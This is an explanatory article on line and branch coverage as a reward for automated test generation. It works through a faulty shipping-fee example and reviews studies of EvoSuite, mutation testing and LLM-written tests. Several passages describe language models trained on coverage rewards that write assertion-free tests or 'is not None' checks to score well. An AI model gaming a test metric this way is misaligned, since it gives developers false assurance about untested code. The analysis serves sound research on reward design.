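# Line and branch coverage as a reward for automated test generation, and how coverage gets gamed

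## What coverage measures and what it leaves out

Code coverage measures how much of a program's code runs during its tests. Programmers use it mainly to find the parts of a program that no test reaches. A machine can compute it cheaply and without any knowledge of what the program is for, which has made it attractive for another job: guiding automated test generation, where a search algorithm or a language model writes the tests instead of a person. Developers of test generators use coverage to steer the search for new tests, to decide which generated tests to keep and, in reinforcement learning, to train the model that writes them. (In reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score, and the training shifts the model towards the kind of attempt that scores well.)

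Coverage shows only that code ran. A test that runs every line of a function gets the same coverage whether it checks the result correctly, compares it with a wrong value, or doesn't check it at all. When a generator is rewarded for raising coverage, writing tests that check nothing is often the easiest way to do it. People call this gaming coverage, though it requires no intent to cheat.

### What a test consists of

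A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program, usually a single function, known as the code under test. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the documentation for the Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and clean up. The test sets up what the code needs, such as a file or a user account, calls the code, compares the outcome with the expected one, and removes its traces so that they don't affect other tests. The comparison is an assertion, a statement that fails the test if a condition does not hold.

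Take a shop whose rule is that orders of 50 or more ship free and all others pay 5. A programmer writes this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The function contains a mistake. It grants free shipping only when the total exceeds 50, so a customer who spends exactly 50 pays 5 and should pay nothing. For every other amount the fee is correct. A unit test for the function can be very short, because there is nothing to set up or clean up:

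```python
def test_large_order_ships_free():
    fee = shipping_fee(60)
    assert fee == 0
```

This test passes, as it should.

### How a tool computes coverage

coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, works in three phases. While the tests run, the Python interpreter notifies the tool of each line it executes, and the tool records the file and the line number. Afterwards the tool works out which lines could have run, using the table of line numbers that Python stores in a compiled file and leaving out text such as documentation strings. The report then sets the two lists against each other:

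> line coverage = executable lines that ran at least once ÷ all executable lines

The single test with an order of 60 runs all five lines of the shipping function, so line coverage is already 100%. Yet the condition "total > 50" was never false during the test, and nobody has seen what happens to a small order. Branch coverage picks up this gap, because it counts the outcomes of decisions:

> branch coverage = decision outcomes that occurred at least once ÷ all decision outcomes

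The function has one decision with two outcomes, and the test produced one of them, so branch coverage is 50%. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* explains that the tool records the line numbers execution moved from and to, then compares these pairs with the possible jumps identified by analyzing the source code. Its combined percentage counts lines and branch destinations together, which here gives six of seven, or 86%. Adding a call with an order of 10 brings every figure to 100%.

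Branch coverage is the stricter measure. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, notes that full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but not vice versa.

The definitions vary somewhat from tool to tool. ISTQB's definition of a branch includes the plain step from one statement to the next. According to JaCoCo's *Coverage Counters*, the Java tool counts only the branches of "if" and "switch" statements and leaves out exception handling. JaCoCo also treats a line as executed once any of its machine-level instructions has run. The layout of the code also affects the measurement. If the programmer had written the shipping rule on one line (`return 0 if total > 50 else 5`), coverage.py would find no jump between lines to record, and one call with an order of 60 would give full line and branch coverage.

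### Five test sets with the same coverage

Suppose five people each write a set of tests for the faulty function. All five call it with orders of 60 and 10, and two also call it with an order of exactly 50.

| Test set | What it asserts | Line and branch coverage | On the faulty code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 100%, 100% | passes | passes |
| B | neither result is None | 100%, 100% | passes | passes |
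| C | 60 gives 0; 10 gives 5 | 100%, 100% | passes | passes |
| D | as C, and 50 gives 5 | 100%, 100% | passes | fails |
| E | as C, and 50 gives 0 | 100%, 100% | fails | passes |

The tests in set A have no assertions, so they would fail only if the function crashed. Set B uses a weak assertion that nearly any behaviour would satisfy. It checks that the result is not None, the value a Python function returns by default, so it would catch a forgotten "return" statement and little else. Both sets would still pass if the programmer had swapped the two fees or typed 5,000 instead of 5.

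Set C checks two results against correct values and would catch the swapped fees. It misses the actual bug because an order of 50 takes the same path through the faulty code as an order of 10, so a tester aiming for coverage has no reason to try 50. ISTQB warns that running a defective statement does not always expose the defect. For example, a division may fail only when the denominator is zero. For such cases, testers use a separate technique called boundary value analysis, which picks inputs at the edges of each range because developers often misplace the edges. For this shop, where totals are in whole units, that means testing 49 and 50.

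In set D, the tester tried an order of 50 but wrote down the wrong expected result. The added test is fault-enforcing, which means it passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects it. A programmer who repairs the comparison will see this test fail and may well conclude that the repair was the mistake. Only set E exposes the bug. Its extra test is fault-revealing, which means it fails on the faulty code and passes after the correction.

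Many generators keep only tests that pass, because language models often write incorrect tests and a failure alone doesn't show whether the test or the code is wrong. For the shipping function, this rule discards the only test in the table that finds the bug and keeps the one that would fail if the bug were fixed.

Tests can also reach full coverage when the program is missing code it needs. If the shop had promised its members free shipping and the programmer forgot to implement it, coverage would not reveal the omission, because there would be no line to leave uncovered. ISTQB lists these defects of omission as a weakness of every technique that starts from the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the related example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorted result can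 reach every line without checking whether the original list has changed.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is right. It may be an assertion, a written specification or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and call the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong the oracle problem. For the shipping function, a machine can compute coverage from the code and a record of its execution, but neither shows that the shop meant an order of 50 to ship free. That fact is in the shop's terms of sale or in somebody's head, and a test generator without access to either must guess the expected value or do without one. Barr and colleagues observe that decades of progress in generating test inputs did not address this part of the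 problem.

Two kinds of oracle get around this with little effort. An implicit oracle checks only that the code does not crash or raise an unexpected exception, and it is the only oracle that set A has. It needs no knowledge of the shop, so it applies to nearly every program. A regression oracle takes the expected value from what the code does now. To produce set D, a tool runs the function with an order of 50, observes a fee of 5, and writes an assertion that the fee must be 5.

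Regression oracles are useful when a later change accidentally alters behavior, such as the fee for an order of 10, because a test built this way will then fail. But Mughal and Bilal (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that an oracle taken from the code catches later changes and cannot catch a bug that is already there. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the "Regression Only Trap": a generator whose tests must pass on the current version cannot find a fault in that version.

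A language model can do better if it gets the shop's rule in writing, since it can then derive the expected fee of 0 from the words "50 or more". Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 35 took the expected behaviour mainly from a written description, 17 from the code or its existing tests, and 17 from the model's own knowledge. Those shares probably make the field look better than it is, because the review left out studies that generate tests for coverage without attending to the oracle. A written description helps only if it is independent of the code. Liang and colleagues note that a description generated from faulty code is still derived from that code, even if the model that writes the tests sees only the description.

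### Mutation score

Unlike coverage, mutation testing depends on what the tests assert. *Real world mutation testing*, the introduction to the Java tool PIT, describes how it works. The tool automatically plants small faults in the code, then runs the tests to see if they fail. Each altered copy of the code is called a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. If a mutant reverses the shop's comparison, so that small orders ship free and large ones are charged for shipping, set C kills it, but sets A and B do not.

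> mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. PIT's *Basic Concepts* gives the example of a variable fixed at 2, where checking whether it is at least 1 gives the same result as checking whether it is greater than 1. Papers differ on whether to count these equivalent mutants in the score. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) divides the number of killed mutants by all the mutants generated, while *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) divides only by those that are not equivalent. With ten mutants, two of them equivalent and six killed, the first method gives 60% and the second gives 75%. Finding out which mutants are equivalent takes work, and running tests against many altered programs takes far more computation than one run with a coverage tool.

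Mutation score does not solve the oracle problem either. One of PIT's standard changes replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". In the shop's case, this turns the faulty code into the correct rule, so the test in set D that enforces the fault gets credit for killing the mutant.

### Report, filter and reward

How much harm these gaps do depends on how people use coverage. Its oldest use is as a report for programmers, where the gaps are tolerable because the useful part is the list of lines that did not run. According to PIT's documentation, coverage can identify only code that is definitely not tested. A programmer who sees a report of 100% can also open the test file and notice that it contains no assertions. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, advise combining coverage with other techniques and warn that a high percentage does not guarantee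 good tests. They consider it an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects, but in their experience, teams that care about coverage tend to take testing more seriously and design code that is easier to test.

With a coverage-increase filter, that person no longer makes the first decision. The filter keeps a generated test only if it executes code that the existing tests do not. Meta's TestGen-LLM is a well-known system with such a filter. Suppose the shop already has set C and a generator proposes a test with an order of 50. The call runs the same lines and takes the same branch as the call with 10, so the filter rejects the test whether it expects the wrong fee of 5 or the right fee of 0.

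The sequence in which tests arrive can make matters worse. If the shop's only test uses an order of 60, a test with an order of 50 covers the missing branch. A filter that counts branches and requires tests to pass will then accept "50 gives 5" and drop "50 gives 0". If the harmless test "10 gives 5" arrives later, the filter discards it as redundant.

A coverage reward is a number, computed from coverage, that a search or training process is designed to increase. *CVeDRL* (2026) trains a model with a reward that grows with the coverage its tests achieve. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the main reward on the results of executing the tests, and adding coverage where exploring unfamiliar parts of a program matters. Harman and colleagues, who worked on test generation at Meta, report any additional coverage as a side benefit that they track but do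 not target.

With coverage as the only reward, all five test sets for the shipping function earn the same score, so training does not favour C over A. If the reward also requires every test to pass, only set E scores lower. Tests without assertions then become the safe choice, because they cannot fail because of a wrong expected value. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write unit tests, gives coverage no weight in its reward, even though it finds that coverage is highly correlated with mutation score. The paper's stated reason is that rewarding coverage encourages assertions that a result "is not None", which are the only kind of assertion in set B.

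## EvoSuite: coverage as a search target before language models

Search algorithms generated tests long before language models did, usually with coverage as the target. Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri presented the best-known such tool, EvoSuite, in 2011. It generates tests for Java classes, and Pynguin is a similar tool for Python. Both start with random tests, run and score them, and keep the random changes that improve the score. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, works like a coverage reward, except that no model learns from it, so the search starts from scratch for each new class.

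### Branch distance

Coverage alone is a poor guide for such a search. In the shipping function, orders of 10 and 49 both leave the condition "total > 50" false, so they give the same coverage, although 49 is much closer to making it true. Branch distance measures that closeness. Fraser and Arcuri's *Evolutionary Generation of Whole Test Suites* gives the example of the condition x ≥ 10 and a test in which x is 5. The distance to making the condition true is 10 − 5 + k, where k is a constant of at least 1. With k = 1, the distance is 6. It falls to 2 when x is 9, and to 0 when x reaches 10 and the condition is true.

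EvoSuite converts each distance d to d/(d + 1), which keeps it between 0 and 1, so a condition with huge numbers can't dominate the score. Then it adds everything up:

> fitness = number of methods never called + sum of the scores of all branches

A branch scores 0 if any test has taken it. If none has, it scores the converted distance of the closest attempt when the tests evaluated the condition at least twice, and 1 when they did not. Lower totals are better. Two evaluations are needed because each evaluation takes only one of the condition's two branches. If a suite's only call used an order of 60, reducing it to 50 would gain one branch and lose the other.

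For the shipping function, with k = 1, five small test suites would score as follows:

| Orders in the suite | Distance to "total > 50" being true | Branch coverage | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not used, only one evaluation | 50% | 1 |
| 10 and 20 | 31 | 50% | 0.97 |
| 10 and 45 | 6 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 10 and 50 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 and 60 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The first four suites have the same coverage but different fitness scores. The search may well try an order of exactly 50, the only input that exposes the shop's bug. But once it has a larger order, the score is perfect with or without the 50.

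### The search step by step

In Fraser and Arcuri's experiments, the search ran like this:

1. EvoSuite creates 80 test suites, each with two random tests. A test is a sequence of statements that create objects, set values and call methods.
2. It runs every suite and computes its fitness.
3. It picks two parent suites, favouring those with better fitness. Among equals, it favours the shorter one.
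4. In three cases out of four it crosses the parents. If one suite contains tests A, B, C, D and the other W, X, Y, Z, a cut in the middle gives the offspring A, B, Y, Z and W, X, C, D.
5. It mutates the offspring. On average one test per suite changes: statements disappear, a number shifts, one method call replaces another, or new statements come in. Sometimes the suite also gains a new random test.
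6. The offspring replace their parents if the fitness has improved, or if it is equal and they are no longer than the parents. The best suites of each generation survive unchanged.
7. The search stops at full branch coverage or after executing a million statements. Later studies set a time limit instead, often of one to three minutes.
8. EvoSuite takes the best suite and deletes every statement whose removal does not lower coverage.

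(The mutation in step 5 changes the tests and has nothing to do with mutation testing.)

Earlier tools usually targeted one branch at a time and could waste much of their search on branches that no input can reach. Fraser and Arcuri give the example of a stack that enlarges its storage whenever it is full. A later check for free space can therefore never fail, so a tool that targets the failing outcome cannot succeed. Evolving whole suites avoids this problem because an unreachable branch adds the same constant to every suite's score.

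They compared the two strategies on 727 public Java classes from five open-source libraries and an industrial project, with 100 runs per class. EvoSuite tended to reach higher coverage on 357 classes, the same on 289 and lower on 81. In the most extreme case, its average coverage was 18 times as high. They judged the strategies on coverage first and test length second. They left out the work of deciding whether the outputs were right, a limitation they acknowledge.

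Later versions of EvoSuite broadened the search target. In *Learning How to Search*, Almulla and Gay describe a default configuration that combines eight fitness functions, including line and branch coverage, output variety, and the number of exceptions thrown. They note that a plain count of exceptions guides a search poorly because it does not show how close a test came to triggering another exception.

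### Where the assertions come from

Like set A for the shipping function, the tests contain no assertions when the search ends. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) describes the separate step in which EvoSuite adds them. The tool runs each test on the class and records what it can observe, such as return values and the results of simple query methods. It then runs the same test on mutants of the class. Where a mutant produces a different value, the tool writes an assertion that the value must match the one from the unchanged class. Finally, it keeps only the assertions it needs to expose the mutants.

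This does much to prevent tests that check nothing. An assertion that the fee "is not None" would expose very few mutants, so EvoSuite would prefer one that states the exact fee. But EvoSuite takes the exact fee from what the code returns now. If the final suite uses an order of 50 to make the shop's condition false, EvoSuite will assert a fee of 5. A mutant with the correct rule will fail that assertion, and EvoSuite will therefore count the assertion as useful. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, found that tests from language models also mostly capture what the code does instead of what it should do.

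EvoSuite's developers meant its assertions to show a person which values to check, and they made the tool prefer short suites to keep that job manageable. They did not expect the assertions to be right on faulty code.

### Experiments with human testers

Fraser and colleagues tested this division of labour in two experiments with 97 people, most of them computer science students at the University of Sheffield. Each participant received a Java class containing five planted faults, along with documentation of its intended behaviour, and had an hour to test it. Some wrote all their tests by hand. Others began with a suite from EvoSuite and were told to edit it so that tests would fail wherever the class was wrong. In the second experiment, 48 people did both, on different classes. These are the averages:

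| Class | Branch coverage, with EvoSuite / by hand | Faults found out of 5 | Tests that fail on the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option (command-line options) | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Rational (fractions) | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
| DocType (XML declarations) | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| ArrayIntList (lists of integers) | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

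On Option, EvoSuite quadrupled branch coverage, but testers using it found slightly fewer faults. None of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. With twelve people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but it would probably have detected a benefit close to the size of the coverage gain. Mutation scores on Option were also similar, at 41% with EvoSuite and 38% without.

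The generated inputs were better than these results suggest. For Option in the first experiment, the initial EvoSuite suites could have exposed an average of three faults if participants had corrected the wrong assertions, but the participants who used them found an average of 0.38. On Rational, participants spent the first 20 to 30 minutes working out what the generated tests did. Across the experiments, most participants kept the suite they started with, even when it was poor.

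Some assertions were hard to judge. One generated test set the name of an XML element to the random string "MGRFCXLD" and then compared a text description of the whole object with a fixed value. A person would have checked the name directly. EvoSuite chose the description because checking it also exposed other mutants. That choice made sense for the mutation score but made the test harder to understand.

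The coverage target also explains some tests that EvoSuite did not generate. For a method that computes the greatest common factor of two numbers, one participant wrote five calls with different pairs, including a negative number. EvoSuite searches for tests that cover each branch, and once every branch is covered, trying more values adds no coverage. Another participant copied an object and checked that the original and the copy returned the same identifier. This check calls the same method twice, and the second call adds no coverage.

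### Real faults in Defects4J

Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, avoided the problem of wrong expected values. They used Defects4J, a collection of 357 real faults from five open-source Java projects, each with a faulty and a corrected version of the code. They generated tests from the corrected version and ran them on the faulty one, so the recorded values were right, as if a developer had generated tests for working code and later introduced the fault. They tested EvoSuite, the commercial tool AgitarOne, and Randoop, which builds tests from random method calls.

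Together the three tools found 199 of the faults, or 55.7%, but only 19.9% of the individual test suites found the fault they were run against. EvoSuite was run ten times per fault. It found 145 faults in at least one run, but only 38 in all ten.

Shamshiri (2016), in *Automated Unit Testing of Evolving Software*, the doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports how often the tests executed the relevant lines and still missed the fault. "Fully executed" means that a suite ran every statement the developers had changed in their repair. For the EvoSuite suites that missed the fault, the shares were:

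| Project | Not executed | Partly executed | Fully executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 36.0% | 18.6% | 45.4% |
| Closure | 50.0% | 30.7% | 19.3% |
| Lang | 42.0% | 23.7% | 34.4% |
| Math | 23.4% | 27.2% | 49.3% |
| Time | 5.8% | 27.4% | 66.8% |

In Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the main obstacle was reaching the code, because many tests needed to build a complicated data structure first. In Time, a date library, two thirds of the unsuccessful suites ran every changed statement. Shamshiri suspects that EvoSuite discarded some of the useful assertions there while removing unstable tests. Pruning with mutants could not have removed them, because the researchers had switched it off.

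To find a fault, a test must run the faulty line, the execution must produce a wrong internal value, and that value must reach something the test checks. A fault in Lang, a library of general-purpose functions, shows how a test can run the faulty line without producing a wrong value. A function for converting text to numbers recognised hexadecimal numbers that start with "0x" but not those that start with "0X". The repair added the capital-letter versions to an existing condition. Nine of EvoSuite's ten suites and all ten of Randoop's executed that condition without exposing the fault. EvoSuite's remaining suite exposed it with the input "-0XeD" and the correct result, −237.

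That success depended on generating the tests from the corrected code, where the check for "-0X" was a branch. The search had to produce such a string to cover that branch. The faulty version had no such check, so coverage would not have guided the search toward that string.

### Comparisons with random tests of the same size

A suite that reaches its coverage goals may find faults simply because it contains many tests. In *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation*, Staats, Gay and colleagues (2012) therefore compared suites generated for coverage with random suites of equal size. On four avionics systems and a NASA example, the random suites found more faults than those generated for branch coverage or for MC/DC, a stricter criterion that requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Aviation standards require MC/DC for critical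 software, which makes it very tempting to let a tool produce the coverage.

In 2015, Gay, Staats and colleagues extended the work to seven systems in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, adding two parts of a medical infusion pump. They created up to 250 mutants of each system and generated tests with a model checker, a tool that can prove or refute statements about a program. When the checker is given a false statement that a branch is unreachable, it refutes the statement with a sequence of inputs that reaches the branch, and that sequence becomes the test.

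On the four avionics systems, suites generated for three of the four coverage criteria did worse than random suites of the same size, finding up to 40.6% fewer faults when the tests checked only the systems' outputs. On the NASA system and the infusion pump, coverage-directed suites generally matched or beat random ones, although they found up to 93.4% fewer of the pump's real faults. Even on these two systems, they usually found fewer than half the faults when they checked only outputs.

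The researchers attribute this to the generator taking the shortest path to each goal and exercising little else. Later steps of the program also often mask a fault's effects by cancelling them before they reach an output that the test checks. Suppose the shop's checkout calculates a shipping fee and then sets it to zero for customers who collect their order. A test can run the faulty comparison with an order of 50 and choose collection. The checkout then resets the wrong fee of 5 to zero before any assertion checks it, but the coverage still counts in full.

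These comparisons did not include EvoSuite, so their percentages may not hold for it. But it also favors short tests, both when it breaks ties and when it deletes every statement that adds no coverage.

Coverage helped when the researchers used it to select from randomly generated tests. For most combinations of system and criterion, subsets chosen to reach the required coverage sometimes found more faults than purely random suites of the same size, by up to 13.1%. Suites generated for the fourth criterion, Observable MC/DC, also did better, mostly equalling or beating random suites. This criterion requires the effect of each condition to reach a point where the test can observe it. Studies disagree on the separate question of whether higher coverage generally goes with better fault detection in existing test suites.

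### The case for searching by coverage

When the code is right, EvoSuite's assertions are right too, and the developer gets them with almost no effort. EvoSuite found 145 faults in Defects4J, which is evidence that such tests can catch real mistakes introduced later. Randoop, which has no coverage goals, found 93. EvoSuite found 35 faults that neither of the other two tools detected, and Randoop found 13 such faults. EvoSuite also covered much more of the relevant classes in some projects. In Math, for example, it covered 78% and Randoop covered 43%.

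Part of that advantage comes from EvoSuite's ability to concentrate on one class, which Randoop lacks. In a separate comparison on 980 classes, Shamshiri found that random search did well on most object-oriented programs. Branch distance helps little when a condition only checks whether a flag is set, because no value is closer to "true" than another. It helps most with conditions on numbers, where each step can bring the test closer to satisfying the condition.

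A coverage search can also find existing faults in the code if an implicit oracle is enough to detect them. In *1600 faults in 100 projects*, Fraser and Arcuri (2015) combined the search with automatic checks, such as whether a method throws an exception it does not declare.

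## Does coverage predict fault detection? The experiments on test suites

Test suites with higher coverage usually detect more faults. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of that is due to the coverage, because such suites also tend to contain more tests. If higher coverage itself improves fault detection, a coverage reward might lead a generator to write better tests, even though coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check the code's behavior.

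### Why the number of tests matters

A new test may run code that no earlier test reached. It also adds another input and perhaps another check, which can expose a fault in code that other tests already run. Two calls to the shipping function, with orders of 60 and 10, give full coverage. A hundred calls with random amounts give the same coverage but are far more likely to include an order of exactly 50.

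Suppose six suites for a larger program gave these results (the figures are invented):

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Faults found out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 70% | 7 |
| 5 | 50 | 80% | 8 |
| 6 | 50 | 90% | 7 |

Across all six suites, higher coverage goes with more faults found. But among the suites with five tests, the one with 50% coverage found no more faults than the one with 30%, and the larger suites show the same pattern. The extra tests may therefore account for the entire difference in faults found, which would make suite size a confounder. The usual remedy is to compare only suites of the same size.

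### 31,000 suites from five Java programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) ran this kind of experiment on a large scale in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They used five open-source Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and their developers' tests. From each system's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), 31,000 suites in total. They used mutants as the faults and excluded any that a system's complete test suite could not kill, assuming these were equivalent to the original program. This removed up to 35% of a system's mutants.

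They scored each suite in two ways:

> raw score = mutants killed ÷ all non-equivalent mutants
>
> normalised score = mutants killed ÷ non-equivalent mutants in code the suite ran

The raw score depends on coverage partly by construction, since no test can kill a mutant in code it never runs. The normalised score measures how well a suite checks the code it reaches.

To measure the link with coverage they used Kendall's tau, which compares the suites in pairs. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always has the higher score, 0 if this happens half the time, and −1 if it never happens. A value of 0.80 means that it happens in nine pairs out of ten. Before they controlled for size, the values for branch coverage were:

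| System | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (Microsoft documents) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.80 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Joda Time (dates) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB is the exception. Its high-coverage suites included tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, every correlation fell. Correlations were generally low (under 0.4) with the normalised score and moderate (0.4 to 0.7) with the raw score. For Joda Time, the correlation almost disappeared. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, which is still high enough to be useful. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage, which is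 nearly the same as line coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find under-tested code, not as a quality target. They write that low coverage may be a sign of an inadequate suite, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They also suggest that maximising coverage may not be the best approach for test generators.

Later papers often cite the result without its conditions. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026), for example, cites it for the general claim that coverage correlates only weakly with fault detection. The experiment shows only that, among random selections of equal size from one program's tests, coverage is an unreliable guide to how many mutants a suite kills. It cannot establish causation, and few of its suites reached very high coverage.

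### The dispute over fixing suite size

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented a seemingly opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills well, and better than branch coverage did. But they were asking a different question. Developers usually want to know if the one suite they have is any good, not which of a thousand suites for one program is best, so the study compared the existing suites of many projects. This comparison suits the developers' question, but it cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effects of other differences between projects, such as how careful the developers are.

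Gopinath and Holmes later addressed the conflict together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They and their coauthors argue that researchers should not hold suite size constant by random sampling. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests, and the number of tests is arbitrary because a programmer can merge ten into one without changing what they check. Coverage and size also rise together so closely that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection.

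Holding suite size constant can also remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. When a developer adds a test to reach an uncovered branch, the suite grows because the developer wanted more coverage. The drop in correlation after controlling for size fits this explanation as well as it fits the one in which size is a confounder.

Another of their criticisms concerns studies that record only whether a suite detects one particular fault. A correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the ceiling is:

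> highest possible correlation = exp(−z²/2) ÷ √(2π × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its right. The correlation can reach at most about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In Closure, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect one particular fault. A random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, so even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.56.

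This ceiling undermines a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, who correlated mutation scores with the detection of single real faults. It does not affect Inozemtseva and Holmes's study in the same way, because they measured what share of many mutants each test suite killed, but the objections about realism and causes still apply to their work.

Chen and colleagues then tried a different design on 231 real faults from Defects4J. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each test that covered something new, as a coverage-increase filter does. At every step they compared the result with a random selection of the same size, and selecting by coverage detected more faults. Until coverage was complete, it also did at least as well as selecting by killed mutants. After that, only mutants could help choose further tests. The most effective method was to select by coverage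 first and then by mutants.

Coverage was a poor criterion for deciding which tests to remove. When the researchers reduced suites while keeping coverage the same, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults. Suites reduced using mutation score mostly kept that ability.

So coverage can help choose among tests that people have already written. But the candidates in this experiment included tests that developers had written to expose the fault, with the correct expected value, so the results cannot show what happens when a machine writes the candidates and is rewarded for coverage.

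### Real faults and a coverage threshold

Most earlier studies measured coverage on the corrected program and then counted the faults that the tests detected in the faulty one. In *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) questioned the assumption that coverage is the same on both versions. A repair can add or remove branches, as the repair for "0X" in the Lang library did, so the same tests may have different coverage before and after it. The researchers found statistically significant differences in coverage and therefore measured everything on the faulty versions.

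Researchers compared statement coverage, branch coverage, weak mutation score and strong mutation score on real faults in four C systems with 145,000 lines in total. They drew the suites from a large pool of tests by developers, by the researchers themselves and by KLEE, a test generator. Weak mutation counts a mutant as killed if it changes the program's internal state right after the altered code runs. Strong mutation requires a difference in the output. Suites that did well on strong mutation revealed the most faults.

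They also found that the number of faults revealed began to rise significantly only once coverage was already fairly high. This may explain some of the conflicting results, since comparing suites below that level would mostly measure noise. If the threshold is real, a reward that gives equal credit for every new branch rewards many that reveal no additional faults.

*Assessment and Improvement of the Practical Use of Mutation for Automated Software Testing* (Titcheu Chekam, 2019), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives two accounts of which measures the threshold applies to. According to the abstract, it applies to all four. But the chapter reports a connection with fault detection only for strong mutation, and no evidence of one for statement coverage, branch coverage or weak mutation.

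The study's strengths are its use of real faults and its testing of suites at many coverage levels. But it includes only four programs, and the researchers drew their suites from a mixed pool deliberately made strong. A generator could reach the same coverage with much weaker tests.

### What assertions contribute

*Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Zhang and Mesbah, 2015) examined the contents of the tests, which none of the experiments above did. It used 6,700 suites built from 5,892 tests and 24,701 assertions in five Java projects.

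In one experiment, researchers kept every test in a project and varied only how many assertions the tests contained. The suites therefore ran almost the same code but differed in how much they checked, like sets A and C for the shipping function. The correlation between the number of assertions and the mutation score was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Because the researchers directly controlled the number of assertions, this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of suites that differ in many ways.

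They also measured assertion coverage, or checked coverage, which is the share of the program's statements that contribute to a value some assertion checks. In Apache Commons Lang, the tests ran 92% of the statements, but the assertions depended on only 59%. Across suites with different assertion coverage, the measure had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 to 0.91 with mutation score.

They then compared suites with equal assertion coverage to see what statement coverage added. Statement coverage still had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.76 with the full mutation score, but when they counted only the mutants killed by assertions, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.63. Much of what statement coverage predicted was crashes, which a test can detect without any assertion.

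Crashes accounted for many of the kills. With all assertions removed, the projects' own test suites still killed between 27% and 72% of the mutants they had killed before. A generator could therefore get a respectable mutation score with tests that have no assertions.

The number of assertions would not be a safe reward either. The assertions in this study were mostly ones that developers thought worth writing, but a generator rewarded for each assertion could write the same one a hundred times.

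### Tests written by language models

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied the same question for test suites written by language models. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a corrected version, and asked 11 models to write tests for both. Two models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there were 13 configurations, which produced 101,123 tests in total. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

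The results depended on which version the model had seen and on what the researchers compared:

| Comparison | Tests written from corrected code | Tests written from faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.86 | weak |
| Between suites from the same model | typically below 0.2 | weak |

The figures are correlations between coverage and the share of bugs detected, and the 0.86 is for average branch coverage. So when the code is correct, tests from models that cover more branches also tend to catch more of the bugs that a later change might introduce. Mutation score had the same correlation, 0.86, and both figures are based on only 13 data points.

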